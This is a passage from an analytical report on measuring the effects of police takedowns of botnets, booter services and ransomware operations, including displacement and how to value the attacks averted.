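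The data are also weaker for the later takedowns. A few gangs may have sent most of the spam caught by a single trap, and from mid-2012, before the Grum and Virut takedowns, the trap's counts diverged from those of Spamhaus, an anti-spam organisation. Edwards and colleagues warn that a model of this kind cannot establish causes.

The same doubts apply to the falls. An unrelated lull could have caused the 14% fall after Rustock, just as an unrelated campaign could have caused the 114% rise after Virut. The study is fairly good evidence that takedowns in those years seldom had a lasting effect large enough to distinguish from ordinary variation, but much weaker evidence for the size of any particular effect.

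### The booter seizures of 2022 and 2023

The records on booters allow a better test, because several organisations count the attacks independently. Vu and colleagues combined four datasets covering July 2021 to June 2023. Two come from Hopscotch and AmpPot, networks of honeypots that record attacks exploiting UDP, an internet protocol that makes it easy to forge the sender's address and that many booters rely on. The third consists of alerts from customers of NETSCOUT, a network-monitoring company. It also covers attacks over TCP, another protocol, but may miss the short, weak attacks typical of booters. The fourth contains the attack totals that booters publish on their websites and have an incentive to inflate.

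In December 2022, police seized 49 domains belonging to 48 booters, about half of those then operating. Twenty-five of them returned under new domains, half of these within 19 hours, and the other 23 never came back. In May 2023, police seized 11 booters, nine of them for the second time. All 11 returned, after a median of 42 hours.

The services that returned quickly after the December seizures did much less business than before. Their new domains attracted 80–90% fewer visits than the old ones had. Slides that Vu and colleagues presented in February 2023 show that NightmareStresser, back under a new name, averaged 1,766 attacks a day in the week before 26 December, down from 5,003 before the seizures. It was still operating in September 2026, when the Justice Department seized another of its domains (Greig, 2026, *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform*).

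Seized sites can lose business without victims suffering fewer attacks, because customers can go elsewhere, so we need attack counts to measure the effect on victims. The percentages in the last two columns below come from the regression coefficients, and the Christmas 2021 column covers the same weeks one year earlier.

| Dataset | Weekly attacks before and after December 2022 seizures | Modelled change, December 2022 | Modelled change, Christmas 2021 |
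|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch (UDP) | 45,000 to 25,000 | −39% | −37% |
| AmpPot (UDP) | 80,000 to 40,000 | −43% | +24%, not significant |
| NETSCOUT (UDP) | 100,000 to 70,000 | −16% | −18% |
| NETSCOUT (TCP) | 300,000 to 240,000 | −1%, not significant | −20% |
| Booters' own totals | Down 18% | −13% | −9%, not significant |

The NETSCOUT figures for TCP show that a before-and-after comparison can greatly overstate a takedown's effect. The count fell by a fifth, or 60,000 attacks a week, but the estimated effect of the takedown is close to zero once the model adjusts for the trend and the season.

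The modelled falls in UDP attacks are mostly smaller than the raw falls but still significant. According to *Taking Down Booters*, the team's own account on Light Blue Touchpaper, the overall fall of 20–40% lasted only about six weeks, and attacks in some datasets then rose above their earlier level.

The May 2023 seizures had no clear effect in any dataset, but the datasets differ in how large an effect they can rule out. For Hopscotch, the 95% interval runs from a 27% fall to a rise of more than 120%, so a substantial benefit remains possible. NETSCOUT's UDP counts are steadier, and their interval runs from a 10% fall to a 17% rise, so a fall as large as the one in December would probably have been visible.

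### From a coefficient to attacks averted

In the Hopscotch data, a before-and-after comparison gives 20,000 fewer attacks a week, or 120,000 over six weeks. The regression coefficient for the December seizures is −0.499, which means attacks fell by 39.3% (1 − exp(−0.499) = 0.393). If attacks had continued at 45,000 a week, there would have been 270,000 in six weeks, so a 39.3% fall averted about 106,000.

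The effect is statistically significant, but the 95% interval for the coefficient runs from −0.972 to −0.026, which means a fall of anywhere from 62% to 3%. The number of attacks averted could therefore be between 7,000 and 168,000, a 24-fold range.

The choice of 45,000 matters less. An analyst could instead start from the 25,000 weekly attacks that occurred. If that was 39% below what would have happened without the takedown, there would have been about 41,000 attacks a week, and the takedown averted about 97,000 attacks.

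None of these figures is a worldwide total, because a honeypot network records only the attacks that use its decoys. The same calculation with AmpPot's 80,000 attacks a week gives about 207,000 attacks averted. Adding this to the Hopscotch figure would probably count many attacks twice.

### A Christmas without a takedown

A seasonal dip could explain most of the Hopscotch result, and this is a more serious problem than the result's wide interval. Police seized no booters at Christmas 2021, but attacks in those weeks still fell by 37% (a coefficient of −0.459). If the same dip would have happened in December 2022 anyway, the takedown averted only about 7,000 attacks instead of 106,000. It may not have averted any, because the difference between the two Christmases could be anything from a 49% fall to an 80% rise, assuming that the errors in the two estimates are independent.

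The model has hardly any ordinary late-December weeks from which to estimate the usual effect of Christmas. Its monthly terms should in principle account for that effect, but the two years of records contain only two Christmases, and the model has a separate term for each.

It isn't even clear whether attacks normally rise or fall around Christmas. Vu and colleagues write that declines are quite common then, but in their February 2023 slides they wrote "usually we see more DDoS at Xmas", and police chose December for the seizures because they expected the same. If attacks normally rise, the counterfactual was above 45,000 a week and the estimate of 106,000 is too low; if they normally fall, the estimate is too high. Collier and colleagues also found a 24% drop in December 2017 and linked it to the sentencing of a British teenager over a booter called vDOS, but a Christmas dip could also explain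 it.

Vu and colleagues respond by comparing the December 2022 and Christmas 2021 falls across datasets. The 2022 fall in UDP attacks is significant in both honeypot networks and in NETSCOUT's alerts, and the booters' own totals also fell significantly. The 2021 fall is significant only in Hopscotch and NETSCOUT. They add that UDP attacks in NETSCOUT's data, the steadiest series, reached their lowest level after the takedown and fell less in 2021.

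This answer is only partly convincing. A downward trend can produce a record low without a takedown, and NETSCOUT's UDP attacks fell slightly further below the projection at Christmas 2021 than after the seizures. One fall can also be statistically significant and another not when they barely differ, as with the booters' own totals, which fell by 13% and 9%. Only the AmpPot data show a clear difference between the two Christmases. Their coefficients put December 2022 about 54% below Christmas 2021, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

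Vu and colleagues conclude that the takedown probably contributed to the fall, but they call the measured effect an "upper bound" on everything that happened in those weeks. By that reading, 106,000 is close to the highest figure the central Hopscotch estimate can support.

### Attack types and countries as comparison groups

A comparison group that the takedown did not target can help to separate the effect of the takedown from the effect of Christmas, because the holiday affects both groups. This method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the targeted group. It assumes that the two groups would have changed alike without the intervention (parallel trends) and that the intervention did not affect the comparison group.

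NETSCOUT's data allow a rough version of this test, with TCP attacks as the comparison group. After the December 2022 seizures, UDP attacks fell by 16% relative to the projection and TCP attacks by only 1%, an effect of about 15%. At Christmas 2021 both types fell by similar amounts, 18% and 20%, so the same subtraction gives roughly zero. This comparison is perhaps the best evidence that the seizures reduced attacks, and it suggests an effect well below the 39% in the Hopscotch data.

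TCP attacks are an imperfect comparison group, however. The 15% estimate is too low if the seizures also reduced TCP attacks, some of which booters sell, and too high if customers switched from UDP to TCP. Collier and colleagues suspected a similar switch to other kinds of attack after the 2018 seizures. The two types also have different seasonal patterns. In some months, NETSCOUT records fewer UDP attacks than usual but more TCP attacks.

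A takedown of booters affects almost every country, but some may be less exposed. After the December 2018 seizures, attacks fell by 49% in the United States and 27% in the United Kingdom, but by a statistically insignificant 1% in France. French schools close for Christmas too, so a holiday dip alone would not explain why attacks fell so much less there. Collier and colleagues suggest that French speakers had their own booters, which is plausible, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the result.

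A takedown can also provoke attacks on a particular country. After police closed the booter Webstresser in April 2018, attacks fell by 24% in the United States and rose by 146% in the Netherlands, presumably in revenge because Dutch police had led the operation. An analyst who used the Netherlands as a comparison group would have greatly overestimated the benefit elsewhere.

National campaigns suit the method better. From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts warning that denial-of-service attacks are illegal, shown only to people in the United Kingdom who searched for booter-related terms. Collier and colleagues compared British and American attack counts, scaled so that both started at 100 in June 2016. In 2017 the slope of the trend was 3.2 for Britain and 5.3 for America. During the campaign the American slope rose to 6.8, while the British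 slope fell to −0.1. Attacks on France, Germany, Poland, Russia and the Netherlands also kept growing until the Webstresser takedown in April.

How much growth the adverts prevented depends on the counterfactual. Without them, the slope of the British trend would have been 3.2 if it had continued unchanged, or about 4.1 if it had steepened in the same proportion as the American one. The American comparison therefore makes the adverts' effect look larger. But attacks on the two countries were already growing at different rates in 2017, so the assumption of parallel trends was doubtful.

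The design also relies on British customers attacking mostly British targets, since the adverts reached people in Britain and the honeypots recorded where the victims were. In logs from one booter, 731 of 1,521 attacks on the Netherlands (48%) came from within the country. If a similar share of attacks on Britain came from within Britain, and attacks from abroad kept growing, attacks by British customers must have fallen considerably for the total to stay flat.

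Moneva and Leukfeldt (2023), in *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks*, tested whether the British result would hold elsewhere. They used data from the same honeypot network to study seven later campaigns in six European countries, and compared those countries with six that had no adverts. Five campaigns had no significant effect. Attacks fell by 36% during the Portuguese campaign and rose by 30% during one of the Dutch ones.

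To check for parallel trends, they ran the same model on a period just before each campaign, when there should have been no effect. Where an effect appeared, they removed comparison countries until it disappeared. Because they chose the remaining countries to make the earlier trends match, that match is little assurance that the trends would have stayed parallel without the campaign.

The Portuguese result also depended on the choice of baseline. A second model compared each week with the last week before the campaign, which had been unusually quiet, so attacks appeared to have risen for most of the campaign. The average over the whole earlier period is a safer baseline, but one significant fall among seven campaigns is weak support for the British finding.

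The British campaign may have worked because of police work that the later campaigns lacked. Moneva and Leukfeldt point out that British police were also visiting potential offenders at home and inviting them to workshops during those months. Even a perfect comparison with the United States would therefore measure the combined effect of the adverts and the visits.

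## How long the effect lasts: rebuilding, replacement and displacement

The booter seizures of December 2022 reduced attacks for about six weeks. Other takedowns have stopped a botnet for a few weeks, for most of a year or perhaps permanently, so duration often affects an estimate more than any other factor. A guess that 50% of activity was suppressed is at most a factor of two too low, because the share can't exceed 100%, while a guess of six weeks for an effect that lasts three years is too low by a factor of 26.

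Harm can return after a botnet takedown because the operators rebuild, their customers move to a rival, or someone else uses the machines that are still infected. Each leaves evidence in different records.

| How harm returns | Records that reveal it | What those records can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The operators rebuild | New servers, samples and campaigns of the same malware | Operators who return under another name |
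| Customers move to a rival | Counts for rival services, or of victims regardless of the tool | Customers who switch to a crime nobody counts |
| Someone else uses the infected machines | Sinkhole logs, compared across botnets | Machines whose malware no longer calls in |

Tracking a single botnet can be misleading. The Russian spammer Pyotr Levashov was behind Storm, Waledac and Kelihos, according to CrowdStrike's *Inside the Takedown of ZOMBIE SPIDER and the Kelihos Botnet*. An analyst who followed only Waledac would have recorded its takedown as a lasting success while Levashov was running its successor, Kelihos.

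### Emotet and Qakbot after their takedowns

Police took over Emotet's servers in late January 2021, and the botnet was inactive for about nine and a half months, until machines infected with TrickBot began installing a new version of Emotet in mid-November. The security company Check Point estimated that Emotet affected 6% of organisations worldwide in both January 2021 and January 2022, and 10% in March 2022. By that measure, it was as widespread as before the takedown within about two months of returning.

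TrickBot topped Check Point's ranking in February 2021 by affecting 3% of organisations, half of Emotet's share the month before. It could have reached first place without gaining any customers, so its rank doesn't show that it filled the gap Emotet left.

Emotet did eventually disappear. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malware Takedowns Show Progress, But Fight Against Cybercrime Not Over* summarises an analysis by Recorded Future, a threat intelligence company, which saw Emotet vanish and return several times. It vanished in May 2023, resurfaced briefly a few weeks later, and had not been seen again by January 2024. Recorded Future thinks the takedown contributed to Emotet's end by making the operators' work harder. Other factors also contributed, including Microsoft's decision to disable macros in documents in July 2022, which blocked one of Emotet's main ways into a computer.

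An analyst who credits the takedown only with Emotet's first period of inactivity would use a duration of about 42 weeks. Crediting it with the final disappearance as well would add every week since mid-2023, and the estimate would keep growing. The shorter duration is easier to defend, because the longer one requires arguing that Emotet would have survived the change to macros if the police had never acted.

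Qakbot's own recovery was weaker. Recorded Future found that its activity dropped drastically in the month after the August 2023 takedown, then grew again to a limited extent, and that criminals had to return to older versions or write new ones. Microsoft reported a small new Qakbot campaign in December 2023.

The criminals who had distributed Qakbot probably didn't wait that long. Cofense, an email security company, described campaigns from September 2023 that used Qakbot's methods, such as replying within stolen email conversations, to deliver DarkGate and later PikaBot. Like Qakbot, both are loaders, which are programs that install other malware. The timing is consistent with the same people being responsible, though similar methods don't prove it.

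According to ransom records, victims of attacks through Qakbot paid about $3 million a month. If those attacks stopped until Qakbot reappeared in December, the takedown averted about $11 million in ransoms. If Qakbot's weak recovery meant a full year without them, it averted $37 million. If the gangs needed only three weeks to find another supplier, it averted about $2 million. The highest estimate is nearly 18 times the lowest, although all three use the same baseline and differ only in how long the attacks stopped.

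### Three malware networks in 2015 and 2016

*Marked for Disruption* followed three malware operations through police action in late 2015. The researchers used records of downloads by 12 million users of Symantec's security software, sampled one day a week for a year. For each operation they counted the malicious files that users downloaded and the web addresses, domains and servers that delivered them.

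Police ran a sinkhole against Dridex, a botnet that steals bank passwords, for 60 days from October 2015, but its use of download servers rose throughout and kept rising until the end of February 2016. The number in the United States, which had led the operation, rose especially sharply. The researchers suggest that the operators may have retaliated, which criminologists call defiance. Another possible explanation is that the sinkhole captured the servers that gave orders to infected machines, while the study counted the servers that delivered Dridex to new ones. The police could have cut the operators off from many infected machines while the operators looked for replacements.

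Dorkbot, a data-stealing botnet, lost much of its server activity just after police seized servers in December 2015, but the drop was brief. Its activity already rose and fell in a cycle of about 12 weeks, and its operators had begun moving between servers before the takedown. Someone who simply compared the weeks before and after the takedown could therefore wrongly attribute a routine drop or server move to it.

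In the third case, the estimated duration depends on what is counted. Upatre was a loader that mainly installed Dyre, another bank-password thief. After Russian police acted against Dyre's operators in November 2015, Upatre's activity fell for several weeks. In mid-April 2016 the number of domains delivering Upatre jumped, as it moved from email services to a file-hosting site and to .ru domains that were probably generated by an algorithm. The number of server addresses it used kept falling. Counting domains would therefore suggest that the effect ended after five months, while counting server addresses would suggest that it was still going on.

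The study had no comparison group, and the researchers say they can only speculate about causes. They could see an operation move to new servers, but not whether a rival had taken over its business. Their results are good evidence that operators adapt, but they don't show how long harm was averted.

### Returns and replacements since 2024

Operation Endgame began in May 2024 with action against six malware families, which a senior German police official said it had rendered "harmless" (Fortune, 2024). One of the six, SystemBC, turns infected machines into relays that hide criminals' traffic. Researchers at Silent Push later found more than 10,000 infected addresses and a new variant for Linux (TechNadu, *SystemBC Infections Exceed 10,000, Including Systems Linked to Government Hosting*). So "harmless" was too strong, but we can't tell what share of SystemBC survived without a comparable count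 from before the takedown.

The May 2025 round of Operation Endgame neutralised about 300 servers and 650 domains, according to eSecurity Planet's *Operation Endgame Dismantles 1,025 Malware Servers*. Its targets included Danabot, a password-stealing program that also worked as a loader. In the same week, Microsoft and American authorities seized domains belonging to Lumma, then one of the most widely used infostealers (programs that collect passwords and other data). Trend Micro found that the number of accounts Lumma targeted returned to its usual level during June and July. Danabot took longer to return. Zscaler identified a new version in November 2025, after nearly six months, and TechRadar's *Operation Endgame 3.0 push takes down more cybercrime servers, disrupting criminal gangs* also lists it among the networks that had resurfaced. The new version is evidence that someone is working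 on Danabot again, but it doesn't show how many victims the malware has.

Some customers appear to have moved to a rival infostealer, Rhadamanthys. The Shadowserver Foundation said it had grown into one of the leading infostealers since the May 2025 takedowns, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Operation Endgame 3.0 Dismantles Three Major Malware Networks*. Police took down Rhadamanthys in November 2025 and obtained its operators' databases, which record more than 525,000 infections between March and November, according to the Shadowserver Foundation's *News & Insights* (2026). The records start two months before the May takedowns, so weekly counts could show whether infections jumped when Lumma and Danabot went offline.

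Rhadamanthys itself then declined. Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update* (2026) counts the servers that control infected machines. Rhadamanthys dropped out of its 20 most common malware families in the first half of 2026, so it had no more than about 65 servers. Over the same period, the count for Vidar, a competing infostealer, rose from 151 to 247.

VenomRAT, which gives criminals remote control of a computer, was another target in November 2025, and police arrested the main suspect. The number of VenomRAT servers fell by 39%, from 185 to 113, while the total for all malware fell by 30%. Relative to that total, VenomRAT declined by only about 13%.

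StealC, the infostealer that police targeted in both June and November 2026, is harder to judge. Shadowserver Foundation's *StealC Historical Bot Infection Special Report* (2026) counts about 385,000 infected devices in the 50 weeks before the June action, or some 7,700 a week. At that rate, the takedown would have averted about 160,000 infections if StealC had stopped completely until November. The 102 servers that Otto reports for November rule out a complete stop, but they don't show how far StealC had recovered. Its customers install the control software on their own servers, so some of the 102 may have belonged to customers the June action never reached.

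### The weighted displacement quotient

Criminologists face the same problem when a patrol in one street sends burglars to the next. In 2003 Kate Bowers and Shane Johnson proposed the weighted displacement quotient (WDQ), which compares the change in nearby crime with the change in the target area:

WDQ = (B₁/C₁ − B₀/C₀) ÷ (A₁/C₁ − A₀/C₀)

A is the crime count in the target area, B the count in a surrounding buffer zone to which crime might move, and C the count in a control area that the intervention should not affect. The subscripts 0 and 1 stand for before and after the intervention. Dividing by C removes changes that occur everywhere, such as a seasonal rise. The quotient makes sense only if crime in the target area fell relative to the control area, so an analyst should check the denominator first.

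For online crime, A could be the number of attacks through the service that police took down, and B the number through its closest rival. Suppose the takedown cuts A from 100 attacks a week to 60, B was 200 before the takedown, and the control count stays at 400.

| Rival's weekly attacks afterwards | WDQ | Net attacks averted per week |
|---|---|---|
| 190 | +0.25 | 50 |
| 200 | 0 | 40 |
| 220 | −0.5 | 20 |
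| 250 | −1.25 | −10 |

Displacement cancels part of the benefit when the quotient is between 0 and −1, and outweighs the benefit when it is below −1. The net effect is the direct effect multiplied by (1 + WDQ). In the invented takedown that averted $2.4 million in harm, a WDQ of −0.5 would reduce the averted harm to $1.2 million.

The choice of control matters a great deal with real data. Cobalt Strike is a commercial tool for testing a network's defences, and criminals use pirated copies of it. Microsoft and two partners acted against those copies in March 2023, but Recorded Future found that criminals set up new servers and were back at the earlier level after a month. In the first half of 2026, Spamhaus recorded a much larger fall, from 3,451 Cobalt Strike servers to 1,110. Servers for Sliver, a free alternative, rose from 1,904 to 3,008. In raw numbers, Sliver's gain was 47% of Cobalt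 Strike's loss, a WDQ of −0.47.

Spamhaus's count of all other malware servers fell by a third, from 16,070 to 10,834. If Sliver servers would otherwise have fallen by the same proportion, their rise implies more displacement, and the WDQ becomes −1.4. The same data therefore imply either that about half of the activity moved or that displacement exceeded the entire reduction, depending on whether we make this adjustment. Neither figure measures the effect of a particular takedown, because Spamhaus doesn't know whether disruption or a change in criminals' preferences caused the shift. A server count is also a poor guide to the number of victims.

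The quotient also depends on whether B covers the alternatives that offenders are likely to turn to. Burglars have to travel, so a buffer zone around the target area is a reasonable guess. A ransomware gang that loses its loader can switch to phishing or buy stolen passwords, and an analyst who counts only other loaders will miss that switch.

### When nearby crime falls too

A positive WDQ means that crime also fell in the buffer zone, an effect criminologists call diffusion of benefits. For example, burglars who don't know where the extra patrols end may also avoid neighbouring streets. Customers of one criminal service may likewise worry that police have infiltrated its competitors, or several services may depend on the same supplier.

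Upatre may be an example, since its activity fell after police acted against the operators of Dyre. Upatre infected machines first and then installed Dyre, so losing Dyre should not have stopped Upatre from spreading. Shared servers are one possible explanation, but the researchers could not establish the cause.

The 30% fall in control servers in early 2026 is weaker evidence. It followed the Endgame round of November 2025, but the 1,025 servers in that round amount to less than a sixth of the decline. Newly detected servers at two Chinese hosting companies, Alibaba and Tencent, fell by about 1,500, and stricter checks on customers could explain that drop just as well as Endgame could.

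Diffusion and displacement also distort estimates that rely on a comparison group. Suppose an analyst uses the rival service in the invented case as the comparison group. If the takedown causes the rival's attacks to fall from 200 to 190 a week, the analyst will assume that the target's attacks would have fallen to 95 without the takedown, and will estimate that it averted 35 attacks a week (95 − 60), when the true number is 50. If customers instead move to the rival and its attacks rise to 220, the analyst will estimate 50 (110 − 60), when the true number is 20.

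### Conficker's infected machines after six years

A botnet's machines can remain infected long after its operators have abandoned it. Conficker was a worm that spread between Windows computers from November 2008. In early 2009, defenders began registering or blocking the domains that its machines looked up for instructions, and its operators soon abandoned it. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) examined sinkhole records up to September 2014 and found that nearly a million machines were still infected.

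To limit double counting when addresses change, the researchers used the average number of different addresses per hour. They then fitted a curve for each of 62 countries. After the peak it has the form:

machines(t) = H·exp(−γ(t − t_peak))

H is the number of infected machines at the peak and γ is the weekly rate of decline. The median γ was 0.009, so the number fell by 37% a year and took about 77 weeks to halve. At that rate, it would take almost ten years to fall to 1% of its peak. The number peaked around the end of 2010, nearly two years after the sinkholes started, because the worm didn't need instructions to keep spreading.

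National clean-up centres help internet providers notify customers with infected computers. The rate of decline in Conficker infections did not differ significantly between countries with and without such centres (p = 0.54). Only a few countries had one, so the test could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Providers may also have ignored Conficker because it no longer seemed dangerous.

The danger depends partly on whether the original operators can regain control. In March 2009 the defenders made two small mistakes in blocking domains, and the operators used them to update part of the Conficker botnet. In April the updated machines installed a program that sold fake antivirus software for $50 to $100. The ring behind the software made $72 million, though not necessarily all of it through Conficker, before police arrested some of its members. A sinkhole therefore averts harm only as long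 as someone maintains it.

Other criminals can also infect the same machines. Asghari and colleagues compared the Conficker records with six weeks of GameOver Zeus records, from a newer and more dangerous botnet, and found that 15% of the GameOver Zeus addresses also appeared in the Conficker data. Matching the addresses day by day lowers the overlap to 6%, which is still high given how rare both infections were. Computers without updates or security software probably caught both, and the overlap doesn't show that Conficker let GameOver Zeus in. Sinkholing one botnet leaves such a computer open to the next, so an analyst shouldn't assume that its owner is safe for as long as the computer contacts the sinkhole.

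### What would show that Sality is irrecoverable

CrowdStrike considers the Sality botnet irrecoverable after the August 2026 operation (Kapko, 2026, *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run*). It argues that the infected machines have addresses only for its sinkholes and that the operator can't repair the weakness CrowdStrike exploited. Sality spreads by attaching itself to program files, so an improved version would have to compete with the old one for the same files.

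This argument is reasonable but has gaps. Most of the machines are behind firewalls or home routers, and CrowdStrike can clear their lists of peers only when they contact a sinkhole. Sality machines also accept any reachable peer that follows the protocol, which is how the defenders got in. The operator could presumably contact publicly reachable machines in the same way, so the isolation may depend on the defenders staying active. The operator has also modernised the botnet before. CrowdStrike's *Who is Salty Spider (Sality)?* says that at least three more advanced versions had superseded the original since 2008, and that the botnet grew significantly in 2017 by exploiting a newly available flaw in Windows.

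The most direct test is whether the operator can still deliver instructions. Sality's operator sent infected machines numbered lists of web addresses to download malware from. The last lists before the takedown were number 25202 on one of its two networks and 31010 on the other. If researchers found a higher-numbered list on an infected machine, with a valid signature from the operator, the botnet would be recoverable. Finding no such list would be stronger evidence that it is irrecoverable if the search included machines that don't contact CrowdStrike's sinkholes.

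Payments to the operator's cryptocurrency wallets would be better evidence of harm, since the installed wallet-swapping program may keep stealing without instructions from the operator. A steady decline in payments would suggest that the remaining installations are disappearing, and comparing that decline with the earlier trend would give an estimate of the theft averted. New wallet addresses on previously infected machines would suggest that the operator had regained control of them.

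Even if the network stayed isolated permanently, the operator could build another. The nearest precedent is Kelihos, which also passed instructions between infected machines. Microsoft and the security company Kaspersky took it over in September 2011, and by March 2012 defenders were taking over a new version, as Sophos describes. Emotet returned after nine and a half months. By early December 2026, only three months had passed since the Sality operation, so the lack of new instructions or a successor by then is weak evidence that the effect will last. A full year without either would be stronger evidence, because it would exceed both the Kelihos and Emotet gaps, and the operator's arrest would make a return even less likely.

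## Putting a value on avoided attacks

The last factor in the formula, the unit loss, converts avoided attacks into money. Analysts usually take it from recorded cases, surveys of victims, or the ransoms that criminals demand. The choice matters a great deal because figures from American agencies imply losses of between about $14,000 and $2.1 million per ransomware attack.

### What belongs in the sum

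*Cyber Loss Model Risk Translates to Premium Mispricing and Risk Sensitivity* (2022) divides the losses from an attack into direct ones, such as repairs, lost time, fines and compensation to clients, and indirect ones, such as lost customers, low staff morale and higher insurance premiums. Attacks also harm people outside the targeted organisation. Romans, in *Getting Ahead of the Ransomware Epidemic*, mentions attacks that forced schools to close and hospitals to send patients elsewhere.

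A ransom is partly a transfer, which moves money from one party to another without using anything up. If a company pays $1 million, it is $1 million poorer and the gang is $1 million richer. An analyst estimating an attack's cost to society as a whole could therefore leave out the ransom but still count repairs, which take up time the technicians could have spent on other work.

There are good reasons to include ransoms in the total. Few people would count a criminal's gain as a benefit, and a payment to a gang abroad is a loss to the victim's country. Ransoms also finance further attacks, though an analyst who counts those attacks in the baseline rate shouldn't add them again. The simplest solution is to give the total both with and without ransoms.

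The same question arises for other losses. Suppose a manufacturer pays a ransom and stops production for two weeks, and some of its customers buy from competitors. The amounts below are invented.

| Item | Loss to the manufacturer | Loss to society |
|---|---|---|
| Ransom | $1 million | None, if the gang's gain counts |
| Repairs and outside investigators | $0.8 million | $0.8 million |
| Lost profit | $1.5 million | $0.5 million, because competitors gained the rest |
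| Compensation for customers' stolen data | $0.4 million | $0.4 million, the harm to those customers |
| Total | $3.7 million | $1.7 million |

Either total can be correct, depending on whose losses the analyst wants to measure. But an estimate that uses one total for some attacks and the other for the rest has no clear meaning.

Harm to patients has no market price, so an analyst has to report it separately or assign it a value. This harm could easily outweigh all the other losses. If one hospital attack in ten led to a death, and we valued a life at $10 million, deaths alone would add $1 million to the average loss per hospital attack.

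### Gootloader: a unit loss from recorded cases

The $28.8 million in past losses from the Gootloader malware can also provide a unit loss, because officials published a number of victims as well. The losses came from ransomware attacks on at least 44 victims in the United States, according to the Department of Justice's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026). The average is about $650,000 per victim. Spread over eight years, the total comes to 5.5 victims and $3.6 million a year. (A start in mid-2018 would give the $3.4 million mentioned earlier.)

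| Time for which the takedown stops all attacks | Known US attacks averted | Averted harm |
|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 0.6 | $0.4 million |
| One year | 5.5 | $3.6 million |
| Five years | 27.5 | $18 million |

The first row shows that averted harm is an average over possible outcomes. If attacks came at random at this rate, about half of all six-week periods would have no attack even if the police did nothing. The takedown might therefore have averted nothing in its first six weeks, or an attack costing several million dollars.

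These estimates leave out a lot:

- victims outside the United States, although Gootloader infected at least 25,000 computers around the world
- American victims whom investigators never identified, or whose attacks they never traced to Gootloader
- any harm from Gootloader infections that did not lead to ransomware
- probably most of the harm to third parties, such as customers and patients

The number of unidentified victims could be large. When the FBI gained access to the Hive ransomware gang's systems, it found that only about 20% of the gang's victims had reported the attack. If the 44 known Gootloader victims were also a fifth of the American total, and the others lost as much on average, the annual loss would be $18 million instead of $3.6 million. Both assumptions are uncertain, since investigators may have found some of the 44 without a report, and companies may be more likely to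 report large losses.

The Justice Department also didn't say what kinds of loss the $28.8 million includes, and the choice of what to include can greatly change a unit loss. In 2022 the FBI received 2,385 ransomware complaints with losses totaling $34.3 million, or about $14,400 each. The Gootloader average is 45 times as high. Natarajan explains in *Cybersecurity Insurance and Data Analysis Working Group Re-Envisioned* that the FBI's total is a lower bound because it excludes lost business, time, wages, files, equipment and outside help with repairs. Those are probably the main costs of an attack for most companies.

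*Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) analysed French police data in which more than 70% of cybercrime complaints did not state a loss. Counting these complaints as zero would make the average loss too low, but leaving them out would probably make it too high, because people who lost nothing have no amount to declare.

### Hive: $130 million in ransom demands

FBI agents entered Hive's control panel in July 2022 and spent the next six months copying the keys that unlock victims' files. They gave keys to more than 300 organisations under attack and to over 1,000 earlier victims, according to The Record's *We hacked the hackers*. In January 2023 the Department of Justice announced that this had saved victims from having to pay "$130 million in ransom demanded". The headline of the press release, reprinted by Lawfare, also refers to demands. But the deputy attorney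 general told reporters that the operation had averted more than $130 million in payments.

Victims pay much less in total than gangs demand, because gangs often accept less than they first ask for and some victims refuse to pay anything. Sophos assumed that the $130 million was the total of the initial demands in the 300 or so attacks, which would be about $430,000 per victim. According to an advisory from CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency, Hive had attacked over 1,300 victims and received about $100 million by November 2022. That is about $77,000 per victim, including those who paid nothing. We need an average that includes them, because nobody knows which of the 300 would have paid.

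At $77,000 each, 300 victims would have paid about $23 million, less than a fifth of the announced figure. This estimate is rough. The $77,000 average is slightly too low, because some of the 1,300 victims had received keys from the FBI and didn't need to pay. The organisations the FBI helped may also have been larger than usual. The attorney general named a school district, a hospital and a food company that faced demands of $5 million, $3 million and $10 million. These demands make up 14% of the $130 million.

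The 1,000 keys for earlier victims are even harder to value. These victims had already paid or refused to pay, so the keys could not prevent ransom payments, but they may have helped some organisations recover files they had given up on.

Neither $130 million nor $23 million includes the downtime that the keys prevented. One Qakbot victim lost more than three times what it paid in ransom, so the savings on downtime and repairs could have been larger than the savings on ransoms. The total harm averted might have exceeded $130 million, but an analyst would need the victims' recovery costs to show this.

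Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, made a different estimate, which Mugglehead reported. It used criminals' behaviour before and after the infiltration to project that all ransomware gangs together would have received $500.7 million in those six months. They actually received $290.35 million, so Chainalysis concluded that the infiltration may have averted at least $210.4 million in payments.

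This estimate seems too high. By CISA's figures, Hive took about 17 months to collect its $100 million, or about $35 million every six months. The Record reports that Hive made at least $100 million in its first year, which would be $50 million every six months. Even if the FBI had stopped every payment to Hive, at least three quarters of the $210.4 million would have to come from lower payments to other gangs. The infiltration may have disrupted some of them, since attackers can work with several gangs, but the Chainalysis estimate would also include the effect of anything else that reduced ransom payments in late 2022.

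### CISA: $9 billion from 4,300 warnings

Since late 2022, CISA has warned organisations when researchers see signs that a ransomware gang has entered an organisation's network but has not yet stolen or encrypted its data. By August 2025 it had sent more than 4,300 warnings, which DeGrazia describes in *CISA's Pre-Ransomware Notification and You* as "potentially preventing an estimated $9 billion in economic damage". The estimate came from David Stern, who ran the programme. According to Cybersecurity Dive, he said it included operational disruption, the cost of responding to an attack, and litigation.

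The list of costs is sensible, but neither account explains how CISA calculated the total. *Key Cyber Initiatives from CISA*, an earlier post by Greene, a CISA official, also gives no method for its estimate that 3,300 warnings saved "hundreds of millions to billions of dollars".

CISA's estimate of $9 billion in averted harm from 4,300 warnings works out to about $2.1 million per warning. If CISA assigned roughly that loss to each warning, it assumed that every warning stopped an attack that would otherwise have succeeded. If only one in ten did, the averted harm would be $0.9 billion at the same loss per attack. For the total to remain at $9 billion, each of those 430 attacks would have had to cost $21 million.

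Some warnings failed. Cybersecurity Dive reported that "many" of the first 60 recipients removed the intruders in time, which implies that others did not. DeGrazia writes that some organisations suspect the warning is a scam. CISA can often deliver a warning within an hour, but the fastest gangs can take control of a network in less than ten minutes. Other warnings may have got intruders removed without averting any harm, because the recipient's own staff would have found them anyway or the gang would have abandoned the attack.

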